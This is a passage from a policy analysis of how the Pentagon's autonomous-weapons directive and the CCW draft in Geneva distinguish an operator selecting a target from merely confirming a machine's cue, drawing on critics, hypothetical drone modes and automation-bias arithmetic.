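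The promised speed slightly weakens the case for this classification. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which includes the operator's time to decide. Horowitz is aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but he worries about it mainly among senior leaders, who may rely on dashboards such as the Maven Smart System for increasingly specific recommendations. He thinks operators in the field have procedures, training and incentives to keep them careful. This is his judgment from experience, and he gives no figures for how often either group accepts a wrong recommendation.

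## The critics' case that confirming a detection is not selecting a target

Scharre and Horowitz place selection at the moment when a person decides to attack. The fullest case that this can leave the person with too little to do comes from Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots. He did not make this argument at first. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, commented on the original text six days after the Pentagon issued it. He noted the list of permitted functions, including cueing, and the proviso about selection, but he objected that the policy "green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, against every kind of target. He summarized the policy as letting machines target machines and men target men, which assumes that the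 person operating a semi-autonomous weapon does the targeting.

In an April 2015 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) asked what the directive leaves for the operator once machines have taken over everything else. The directive's 2012 text defined selection only as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". Gubrud wondered whether that meant a commander making a decision, an operator sending commands to a weapon, or a system reporting that it had detected some targets "and getting a 'Go'". He feared that if the question stayed open, the answers would grow more permissive as the technology advanced.

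Gubrud's objections to relying on a "Go" signal do not depend on the meaning of "select". He describes weapons that need only this signal as "nearly autonomous" and argues that engineers could easily modify them to work without it. He also thinks operators who "just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability" lack meaningful control.

Gubrud counts a weapon as autonomous when it can complete an engagement without further human intervention. This test is much stricter than the department's. Most of his essay is about homing missiles, many of which he reclassifies as autonomous. But a drone that cues a target and waits for a human's answer is not autonomous even by his test.

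Gubrud's point about modification is also weaker than it sounds, because under the directive, and in Tan's view, technical capacity alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The point has more force for a treaty, since an inspector could not tell by looking which of two identical drones waits for permission. Gubrud's remedy is an encrypted record of each decision and the data behind it. He would also require an accountable operator to act deliberately whenever there is a choice between possible targets, or a judgment that sensor data show a valid new one. An operator who studied a cue before approving it would satisfy him, so his argument allows that confirming can sometimes be selecting.

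### How widely critics share the argument

Human Rights Watch does not make this argument in either of its reviews of the directive, both written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In their April 2013 *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, the two organizations call semi-autonomous weapons the "lowest level" of autonomous systems that the directive covers. They equate them with their own category of human-in-the-loop weapons, give armed drones as the example, and say they will concentrate on fully autonomous weapons.

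If anything, their wording favours the department. A human-in-the-loop weapon now requires "a human command in order to select targets and deliver force", which removes most of the ambiguity in their 2012 category, so nothing the machine does before the command, including cueing, counts as selecting. They come closest to Gubrud when they count some supervised weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. They do not extend that reasoning from operators who may override to operators who must approve, though someone could.

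In their 2023 review, Human Rights Watch and the clinic mention semi-autonomous weapons mostly in passing, again with remotely operated armed drones as the example. They criticize the waivers of senior review, the vagueness of "appropriate levels" of human judgment, and the deletion of several references to "control". They prefer that word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. They discuss other changed definitions but not the new one for target selection. Their proposed ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control might cover a weapon whose operator approves blindly, but they do not say whether it would.

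Michael Carey, who wants more autonomy, also criticizes empty approval. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, he writes that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds "is not exercising judgment" and is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Carey thinks that human approval requires a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He would have commanders choose in advance which classes of target a system may attack, and the areas and hours in which it may do so alone. Both Carey and Gubrud think hurried approval is worth very little, but Carey wants to stop relying on human approval, while Gubrud wants to strengthen it.

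### Choosing from a list and approving one target

Neither of them distinguishes between an operator who picks from several candidates and one who approves a single candidate. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and the chair of ICRAC, does so in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which adapts a five-level scale from research on how people supervise machinery. The table gives his levels and verdicts, and the last column adds the class each level would fall into under the directive.

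| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No role specified | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Semi-autonomous, if the weapon has any autonomy |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Could be acceptable | Semi-autonomous |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable | Semi-autonomous |
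| 4 | Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 5 | Selects a target and starts the attack | Nothing | Unacceptable | Autonomous |

Sharkey draws the limit of acceptable control between a human choosing from a list of targets and a human approving a single target, but the directive classes both as semi-autonomous. His verbs reflect that limit. In the version of his scale in *losing control of our humanity*, published by ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, a human "selects" at level 1 and the program "selects" from level 3 onwards. At level 2 the program "suggests" and the human "chooses", so "selects" applies to neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt the scale with small changes and keep the same verbs, which shows that the usage has spread among critics but is not independent evidence that it is right. They would use the scale to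 write rules that set the legally required type of control according to where the military uses a weapon and how the weapon performs its tasks.

The wording of Sharkey's third level assumes that approving a target differs in kind from selecting one, but he does not argue for this. His objection is psychological, since he expects automation bias in people who receive one computer-generated answer. It would lose its force for any weapon whose operators did check each proposal. He also worries that a ranked list may push the operator towards the top entry, and that an operator who is distracted or short of time may overlook that a target is illegitimate. His concern is whether the operator deliberates, and a single box makes that less likely.

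### Whether searching is part of selecting

Critics can find a broader meaning of "select" in an older definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC (2016) reported on a meeting it held in March 2016 with representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. Its working definition covered any weapon that can "select (i.e. search for or detect, identify, track, select)" and attack targets without human intervention. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon do everything in that parenthesis except the final "select". By the ICRC's definition, a drone that cues targets has therefore already done much of the selecting before the operator looks at the screen.

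The ICRC's definition explains "select" with a list that ends in "select" itself, so it is hard to say how much is left for the operator. That last item could easily be the operator's part, which is how the department sees it. The definition also requires the weapon both to select and to attack without human intervention, and a drone that waits for an operator's approval does not attack without human intervention. The definition therefore gives critics a broader meaning of "select" without making the drone autonomous. The ICRC told the meeting that it was not using the definition to establish a prohibition. Some participants still found it too broad, particularly for regulation, because it covered existing weapons that states regard as lawful.

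Another remark at the meeting may help the critics more. One speaker described a system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds fired at military bases. According to the ICRC's summary, the system had some autonomy in "detecting, tracking, selecting and attacking targets", while the commander kept the decision to attack by choosing when to activate it. The speaker was defending the weapon, but described a machine that selects targets after a commander has decided to attack. Scharre and Horowitz treat selecting and deciding as the same act. If the two can be separate acts in ordinary military usage, an operator's decision to attack does not by itself prove that the operator selected the target.

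The ICRC has since dropped the list of tasks. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. "Locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and the paper does not cover computer tools that help people decide. The ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance what it will strike, or exactly when and where. An operator who approves a vehicle that software has boxed and labeled knows all of this, if the label is right.

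Critics of hurried approval can still draw on the paper. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process. An operator who approves an attack without making that determination does not meet this duty, whatever the weapon's class.

### The argument step by step

None of these critics sets out the whole argument that confirming is not selecting. Put together from Gubrud's question, Sharkey's third level and the ICRC's older definition, it would run as follows:

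1. To select a target is to pick one object out of those present.
2. When a weapon cues a target, its detector does this.
3. An operator who sees only one box can allow or refuse an attack on the object inside it, and can do nothing else.
4. Allowing or refusing an attack on an object that a machine has picked out is not picking it out.
5. So the machine has selected the target and the operator has not.

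If the critics are right, the weapon cannot be semi-autonomous, because no operator controls the decision to select. But it is not autonomous either. The glossary defines autonomous weapons as those that can select *and* engage without further intervention, and this one cannot engage until someone approves. The argument therefore leaves a fairly ordinary kind of weapon outside every class in the directive. Gubrud's "nearly autonomous" would fill the gap. Defenders can reply that the drafters surely did not intend a gap. That is a good reason to doubt that they meant "select" in the critics' sense, but it does not show that the operator selects in the ordinary sense of the word.

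The claim that the detector selects the target is true only of some displays. Software might score forty vehicles on a road for their resemblance to a tank and draw a box around every vehicle that scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 90 per cent it might box one vehicle, which the operator would confirm, and at 60 per cent it might box six, from which the operator would choose. Gubrud points out that any such threshold has to be short of certainty, because otherwise the weapon would never hit anything. Somebody must therefore set the threshold, which the directive does not mention, and that person may unintentionally determine whether the operator selects the target.

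A single box can also mean different things. If a lone truck is crossing an open field, there are no other vehicles to reject, and the operator's yes or no covers every choice. On the busy road, a single box means the software has rejected thirty-nine other vehicles. An operator who sees only the cropped picture inside the box cannot tell these situations apart.

The argument is strongest in that last case. The operator has one labeled candidate, two buttons and no wider view, and cannot ask what else is on the road. The operator can only check the label, and perhaps not even that if the image is poor. Saying that this person selected the vehicle uses the word "selected" very loosely.

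### When the operator knows more than the cue

The argument fails if the same operator has watched the road through the drone's camera for ten minutes before the box appears. The operator then already knows the scene and can see that the vehicle has been parked beside a farmhouse. Instead of only allowing or refusing, the operator can ignore the box and point the sensor at a different vehicle.

Crews often have such a view. CSIS reports that a Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone typically involves three to six people, including someone who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. However, Carey describes a Ukrainian plan for fewer operators to supervise more aircraft, and an operator with a dozen feeds may know little about any of them beyond what the software marks.

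The argument also fails when the operator knew about the target beforehand. If scouts report a rocket launcher beside a barn, and the drone flies there and draws a box around a launcher, the operator who approves it is confirming that it is the one the scouts reported. The operator selected the target before the drone detected it, as a pilot does when firing at a radar they believe is there.

Such knowledge goes out of date, though. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the drones instead sent each detection back to an operator, the operator would have to judge whether the detected tank was one of the originals. If the operator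 could not tell, the earlier decision to attack the formation would not settle whether to attack that tank, and approving the strike would be a new decision based on the machine's detection.

In all these cases, whether an operator selects a target or merely approves one depends on what the operator learned before the box appeared, even when the screen and button are the same. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, urges the department to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. That advice also suits weapons that cue targets.

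### What a refusal is worth

Defenders can accept that the detector picks out the object and still argue that the operator has a significant role. A weapon that waits for approval does not attack if the operator fails to respond. Sharkey's own scale partly supports this. He objects to the time-limited veto at level 4 partly because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. That objection does not apply at level 3, where the attack needs somebody's approval, although he calls both levels unacceptable. If the software labels a family's van as a military truck, the operator's power to refuse may be the family's only remaining protection.

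If the software shows six vehicles one at a time, an operator who turns down four and approves the fifth has in a sense chosen among them. This choice is worse than one made from a screen showing all six, because the operator cannot compare the vehicles and does not know what is coming next.

But an operator can refuse only the detections the machine shows, so refusal does nothing about a vehicle that the software missed. An operator who has only the box and its label to go on is also as uninformed when refusing as when confirming. The power to refuse is therefore real when the operator has some way to discover that the label is wrong, which is also where the critics' argument is weakest, but it is much less useful to an operator with only a cropped image and two buttons.

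Another reply is that every sensor filters what its user sees. A thermal camera shows heat but not color, and a radar display leaves out nearly everything. People also filter information for each other. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which argues that people should concentrate on certifying such weapons, recounts how NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The weapon was a GPS-guided bomb, which flies to coordinates it has received. The intended target was Yugoslav. The planners had a flawed picture of the city and were badly wrong about the building, but they still selected it.

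Gubrud accepts much of this. He compares both human and robot shooters to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things. Filtering alone therefore cannot make the operator's role meaningless, because then nobody who relied on radar would ever have selected a target.

The reply goes too far if it is used to excuse every filter. A thermal camera leaves forty warm vehicles on the screen for a person to compare. A detector that shows only one of them has removed the other thirty-nine based on its own classification, and the operator may have no way to bring them back. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, and an official could check for it by asking whether the operator can see what the software left out.

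### Whether "identification" helps the critics

Gubrud was responding to the 2012 text. The first step of the argument is hard to support under that text, because picking an object out of a scene is not yet determining that a weapon will engage it. The 2023 change from "determination" to "identification" makes that step easier to support, since a detector does identify things.

The change does not turn an ordinary cue into a selection, because the glossary still lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify and cue potential targets. But it may matter for displays that recommend attacks. Software that reports "tank, 800 metres" has identified a potential target, whereas software that reports "attack this tank now with missile two" has arguably identified a target *for engagement*, since it has singled out one vehicle and matched it to a weapon. If so, critics have a case against such displays. Defenders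 could answer that the tank is still only a potential target until the operator agrees, which is also consistent with the text.

The new definition may help the critics more through what it requires of the operator. It must also cover selection by autonomous weapons, but the proviso applies it to the operator, who must keep control over the decision to select and therefore over the identification of the target. An operator who can see a vehicle well enough to tell a tank from a tractor plausibly has that control, while one who sees only a label and a blurred image controls only whether the missile is launched. Nothing in the directive confirms this reading, and the department called its 2023 changes clarifications, so it probably did not intend to raise the standard. The wording would still support an official who wanted to require that a cueing display show its operator enough to identify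 the target.

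## Whether the definition can tell selection from confirmation in real weapons

An official classifying a weapon has to apply these definitions to particular screens and buttons. Suppose the drone over the road carries an object detector, software trained to find military vehicles in video. Its makers have built four ways of using it, with the same camera, detector and missile in each. Forty vehicles are on the road, and six score high enough for the detector to draw boxes around them.

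### One drone in four modes

In marking mode the detector is off. The operator recognizes a tank in the video and taps it, and the missile goes there. In picking mode all six boxes appear and the operator taps one. In yes-or-no mode only the highest-scoring vehicle gets a box, with one button to attack it and another to reject it. In countdown mode the same single box appears beside a twenty-second countdown, and the drone fires when it ends unless the operator has pressed "stop".

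| Mode | Who singles out the vehicle | What the operator has to go on | If the operator does nothing | Class under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | The operator, from forty | The whole video | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Picking | The detector cuts forty to six, and the operator takes one | Six boxes with labels, and the video around them | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Yes-or-no | The detector | One box with a label, and however much video the display leaves in view | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
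| Countdown | The detector | The same, for twenty seconds | Attack | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the operator can stop it in time |

Marking mode fits the definition easily, because the operator chooses an individual target and the software's tasks, tracking and guiding, are both on the glossary's list. Picking mode adds acquiring, identifying and cueing, which the list also allows for potential targets. The operator then taps one vehicle to identify it for engagement.

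In yes-or-no mode, where the operator approves or rejects a single proposed target, everything the machine does is still on the directive's list of semi-autonomous functions. The weapon's class therefore depends on the condition that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The glossary sets no minimum number of candidates, amount of video or time for that decision. An official who wanted to classify this mode differently from one in which the operator picks from several candidates would have to base the difference on the word "identification", and the weapon would then fit no class. The official would far more likely classify both as semi-autonomous. Sharkey's scale draws its main division between these two modes, choosing from a list and approving one proposal.

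In countdown mode the drone counts as autonomous, because the glossary's test is whether a weapon can engage "without further operator input after activation", and the drone attacks if the operator does nothing. A manufacturer might object that an operator who lets the clock run down because they agree with the label has made a decision. That could be true psychologically, but the operator has still given no input, and the clock also reaches zero when the operator has fainted or the enemy is jamming the link.

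The length of the countdown also affects whether a weapon counts as operator-supervised. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Twenty seconds may be enough, but two seconds could hardly be, so a drone with a two-second clock would be autonomous without being operator-supervised. The yes-or-no definition has no such requirement. An operator who gets two seconds to approve a target before the box disappears is under the same time pressure, but the weapon's class stays the same. The Department of Defense requires interfaces that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engagements, but this applies to every class of weapon, so a poor interface violates the requirement without changing the weapon's class.

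That yes-or-no screen could look identical to a countdown screen, and their classes would differ only because of what the drone is set to do when time runs out. An engineer can easily test this setting by cutting the link during a trial and seeing whether the drone fires, but the trial would not show whether operators look at the picture.

The classes also apply to weapons and their modes, not to individual attacks. An operator in countdown mode who presses "attack now" after five seconds has done the same thing as an operator who presses "yes", but the drone is still autonomous. If the makers put all four modes on one menu, the department treats the drone as an autonomous weapon for approval purposes. The definition therefore draws a clear line through the four modes, but it separates weapons that wait for an operator to act from weapons that don't. A mode in which the operator marks a tank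 unaided is in the same class as one in which the operator says yes to the machine's only suggestion.

### The Army's ATLAS notice

Less information is available about real weapons than about hypothetical ones. In a February 2019 notice, the US Army invited companies to discuss the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), which was meant to use computer vision and machine learning to let ground combat vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Quartz reported the plan under a headline about tanks becoming AI-powered killing machines.

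The Army then added to the notice that the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the notice did not signal a change of policy, and that the department would check the program's use of AI against its legal and ethical standards.

None of this settles how to class ATLAS. The directive governs autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, so a tank that fired by itself would also be "subject to" it. The verb "engage" in the notice was ambiguous. ATLAS is a cueing system if the notice meant that a crew using it would engage faster, but not if it meant that the software would engage. The added passage could have resolved this by promising that the gun would not fire at any target until a crew member had approved that target, but it did not.

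In March 2019, Army officials told Breaking Defense that the ATLAS software would alert the soldier, who would still have to judge whether the object was hostile. On that account, ATLAS is a picking or yes-or-no system. The detector finds the vehicle in the gunner's sight, and the gunner decides using the sight picture, what the crew can see and what they have heard over the radio. That makes ATLAS semi-autonomous under both the 2012 directive, which was in force in 2019 as amended in 2017, and the 2023 version.

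The speed requirement deserves more attention than it got. If a crew now needs thirty seconds from starting to search to firing, a threefold gain in speed leaves ten seconds for everything, including the gunner's look at the picture. The machine could save most of those twenty seconds on searching and swinging the gun round, or it could cut into the gunner's time to think, and the weapon's class would be the same in both cases.

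### A missile that chooses among ships

The Pentagon classes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous. Critics have disputed this since November 2014, when John Markoff described a 2013 test in the *New York Times*. After a B-1 bomber launched it off California, the missile lost contact with the aircraft partway through its flight and then chose which of three ships to attack. The Pentagon said people were sufficiently involved in the targeting. Its research agency and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would not explain how the missile chooses, because the method is secret. In Gubrud's view, the missile operates autonomously while it searches for the enemy fleet.

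Who picked the target depends on what the crew selected before launch and has little to do with the missile's sophistication. If the crew chose one warship and the software compared each ship it met with a description of that warship, the crew picked the target and the missile recognized it. If they chose a flotilla, the missile may choose which vessel to hit, because the glossary lists a particular flotilla as an example of a specific target group. If they told it to sink any destroyer of a certain type in a stretch of sea, they selected neither an individual target nor a specific target group, and the same missile would be autonomous on that flight.

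In each case the crew act on information that is already getting old when the missile launches, and they do not see the ship it finds. The missile does not cue anyone to the target, so there is no confirmation step.

The clause on homing munitions, which relies on procedures, also fits this missile awkwardly. In the test, software had to tell three ships apart. A missile that does this itself can still be semi-autonomous under the core rule if its users intend it to hit only what they selected, but its classification then depends entirely on that intention and on software that outsiders cannot inspect.

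### Drones that can do more than their operators let them

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, raise the opposite problem, because the machines could go further and people seem to be restraining them. Tan reports that the drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm through the company's Lattice software. He also reports that Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can step in, which is countdown mode or close to it. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which is yes-or-no mode. In describing the interview, Tan does not say what the operator sees at that moment or how long the operator has to decide.

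If the interview describes the drone as fielded, the drone proposes the target, the operator approves it, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. Tan concludes that "system design and standard operating procedure" keep it so, but the two restrain the drone differently. The drone cannot engage alone if its software prevents it from firing without approval. If only procedure requires approval, the drone can still engage alone, which makes it autonomous on a literal reading of "can select and engage".

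The semi-autonomous definition supports the opposite conclusion because it depends on intention, but it doesn't specify whose intention counts. Anduril may intend a weapon to have a supervised mode that a particular army never plans to use. The department's flow chart for senior review includes the question of whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, which suggests that the relevant intention is the department's own. So an Altius with an unused supervised mode would probably count as semi-autonomous, based on a plan that a later commander might want to change.

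The directive binds only the US department, but its categories also sort most of Tan's other examples, several of which come from foreign forces:

- Operators piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, until the final dive, and the munition could then follow the target they had chosen even if the link failed. This is marking mode, and semi-autonomous.
- In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then identify and rank targets with onboard vision after losing the signal. Ranking within a group that an operator has selected is on the glossary's list, so this too is semi-autonomous, as long as the groups were specific ones.
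- Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, select and attack targets with no operator at all, and is autonomous.

The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, can't be clearly classified as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and munition. The maker, STM, says that an operator carries out its strikes and disputes that it was autonomous there. The drone was semi-autonomous if an operator had approved each target before the link ended, and autonomous if nobody had. People who agree on the definition could still disagree about this drone, because classifying it requires a record of what the operator did.

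### The tanks that scattered

Tan's example of scattered tanks tests the part of the definition about groups. At launch, there is little doubt that the brigade picked the target, using aerial reconnaissance twenty minutes old, and the glossary lists a tank formation as an example of a target group. But by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed.

Some of the tanks may have moved only as far as the nearest trees. But a tank driving cross-country at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so by then any tank in the formation could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks that the reconnaissance never saw could be in the same area.

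Tan thinks that letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, though he calls the question uncertain. The directive settles more of the question than he allows, because it requires a weapon that cannot keep within its commander's limits to break off or ask an operator. If the brigade ordered a strike on a formation at a place, and the formation is no longer there, the swarm should do one of these. But commanders define their own intentions, so a brigade that ordered the destruction of "those tanks, wherever they have gone" would have given the swarm room to continue.

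Whether the swarm is semi-autonomous then depends on how it recognizes "those tanks". If a surveillance drone has kept every vehicle in view since the first sighting, the swarm is still attacking the objects that the brigade selected, however far apart they are, and is semi-autonomous. If the track broke and the swarm attacks whatever matches the model, it is an autonomous weapon, because it is attacking a type of target, which the glossary expressly excludes from specific groups. Sending each doubtful tank back to an operator helps only if the operator sees something better than the label "tank", which would fit every tank in the area.

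### Tan's proposals

Tan's first proposal for the pending update follows from this example. He wants the Pentagon to spell out how tightly bound a specific target group must be and to address the edge cases. This would be an improvement and would not be hard to draft. Although Tan does not offer such wording, a rule might provide that a selection lapses once nobody can connect the objects in front of the weapon with those the operator selected.

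He also wants the directive to anticipate what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions and present courses of action to commanders. He finds it unclear which of the directive's categories would cover such systems, partly because autonomy may come to reside more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon.

In such a network, cueing software might propose a plan that assigns twelve drones to twelve vehicles in four villages, and a commander might approve it with one yes. Each vehicle is an individual target, so the core rule could cover all twelve. But if the commander has looked at the plan and not at the vehicles, the approval rests on less scrutiny of the targets than any in the yes-or-no example. Calling the twelve a specific target group would also be a stretch, because the software created the group by listing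 the vehicles, while the glossary's example groups exist before anyone attacks them.

Tan proposes no change to the treatment of a single cued target. He describes the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as depending on "target judgment", and when discussing the Altius he treats an operator's final say over engaging or aborting as enough to keep a human in the loop. Even with all his proposals adopted, yes-or-no mode would still be in the same class as marking mode.

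### The wording in Geneva

The other attempt to draw a line is taking place at the United Nations in Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The debate there involved the same words as the Pentagon's 2023 revision. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, an account of the September 2025 session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the Chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without a human user's intervention, and one of the most debated issues of the week was whether to add "identify".

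The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), restores the word "identify". It characterizes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. Adding a requirement normally makes a definition cover fewer weapons. A state could claim, for example, that the person who loaded a target profile had done the identifying, so its weapon only selected and engaged targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair restored the word together with a new subparagraph, under which a human operator setting the parameters of the target does not exclude a system from the characterization.

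The draft's definition classifies the four modes much as the directive does. In marking, picking and yes-or-no modes, a person intervenes before the drone engages, so a drone with only those modes falls outside the definition. Countdown mode falls inside it. The word "identify" doesn't help critics of cueing and may slightly weaken their case. Because the draft lists identifying and selecting as separate tasks, a detector that has labeled a vehicle has identified it but not necessarily selected it. The Pentagon's glossary gives critics more support because it defines selection as a kind of identification.

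The December draft also asks states to reduce automation bias in the use of these weapons. That provision would not cover a yes-or-no drone, because its operator has to answer, even though operators are perhaps most likely to go along with the machine when using this kind of drone.

The bigger difference from the directive emerged in September 2026. Hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, set out the group's understanding of the characterization, which had become paragraph 25. According to an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, that the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on those criteria.

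On that understanding, an Altius that could complete an attack alone would count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if operators approved every strike, while the directive would probably call it semi-autonomous. The Geneva wording still doesn't go where critics of confirmation want, because it excludes a drone that physically cannot fire without an operator's approval, however little the operator sees. The Chair's statement also leaves open whether a drone is "capable" of something it could do only after a software change, which is Gubrud's worry about weapons that need only a "Go" signal.

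States spent part of their last week debating where to put the word "specific" in the exception for targets chosen by people. The Chair had proposed "specific group of targets". In the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh argued for "group of specific targets", because under the Chair's wording a system might pick individual targets from a broad category. Under Bangladesh's wording, a person would have had to determine each target in the group. Panama and Colombia also preferred this wording, which they attributed to the International Committee of the Red Cross. South Korea and Spain thought that a second "specific" added little.

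Ireland's objection concerned the problem of Tan's tanks. The operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels, and Ireland feared that the exception would cover systems that operate for long periods or travel far. It supported Brazil's proposed addition, which, according to Panama's summary, would refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

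The Chair kept his word order and explained that a specific group is one that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A weapon still meets the characterization if the system decides which objects within a class to attack. His example is nearly the same as the directive's, and he mentioned no time limit, so the scattered tanks are no easier to classify under the Geneva characterization than under the directive.

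Critics could use the Chair's phrase "themselves determined", since a commander who approves a group assembled by software has arguably not determined it. But the phrase applies to groups, and it comes from the Chair's explanation, not the paragraph itself. It also contrasts with the Pentagon's text, which dropped "determination" in 2023. The US delegation asked for paragraph 25 to refer to "a human being", although the US directive had dropped "human" from its definitions.

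The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. At a meeting to prepare for the November conference, transcribed as the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair recommended that the conference endorse the agreed elements, without prejudging what kind of instrument they might lead to, and decide how the group should continue. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the result used as the basis for negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

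The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it and to open negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. The review conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without agreeing to those negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Paragraph 25 can change in those two years, since the Chair called it a working characterization, and the Pentagon can keep a different definition.

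## Whether operators reject wrong cues

An operator's approval of a target means little unless the operator would have refused a bad one. The directive's definitions include no test of how often operators refuse bad targets, although psychologists have studied the question for decades. Automation bias can lead operators to act on a wrong cue (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the machine gave no cue (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because a machine gave it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

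### Two operators and a hundred cues

Suppose the software on an armed drone cues 100 vehicles as enemy trucks, but only 80 are enemy trucks and the other 20 belong to civilians. If the operator rejected none of the cues and the drone attacked every vehicle, 20 of its 100 attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

Suppose that an operator has to approve each attack. A hurried operator and a careful one both accept 95 per cent of the right cues, but the hurried operator accepts 90 per cent of the wrong ones and the careful operator 10 per cent.

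| Who decides | Right cues accepted (of 80) | Wrong cues accepted (of 20) | Attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Hurried operator | 76 | 18 | 94 | 19% |
| Careful operator | 76 | 2 | 78 | Under 3% |

Under the directive, both operators have selected their targets, so the drone is semi-autonomous whichever of them uses it, even though the hurried operator is barely better than no operator.

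The arithmetic works for any such weapon. If *p* is the share of cues that are right, *a* the share of right cues that the operator accepts and *b* the share of wrong cues that the operator accepts, then

wrong attacks ÷ right attacks = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*b* ÷ *a*).

The first factor depends on the software and where it is used. The operator affects only the second, *b* ÷ *a*, which is about 0.95 for the hurried operator and 0.11 for the careful one. Refusing many cues does not by itself reduce the share of attacks that are wrong. An operator who rejected half the cues at random would spare about ten of the 20 civilian vehicles, but one attack in five would still be wrong, because *a* and *b* would be equal.

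If the same drone flew over a road with few enemy trucks, perhaps only 20 of its 100 cues would be right. Even the careful operator would then approve eight wrong cues along with 19 right ones, so about 30 per cent of the attacks would hit civilians.

### A wrong recommendation on paper

Real values of *a* and *b* are hard to find, but experimenters have deliberately given people wrong recommendations to see how they respond. An early military example concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was designing so that controllers could redirect it in flight to a target that had just appeared. The designers had to choose how much the software should help a controller decide which missile to divert.

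Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether operators reject wrong cues, using 64 undergraduates from a systems engineering class at the University of Virginia. After about an hour and a half of training and a quiz they had to pass, the students each worked through two scenarios, choosing a missile from a printed table of missiles and targets. In one scenario, small circles in the table ranked three candidate missiles by how well they fitted the new target. Half the students also received intelligence that made the ranking algorithm's recommendation wrong and that the algorithm could not take into account.

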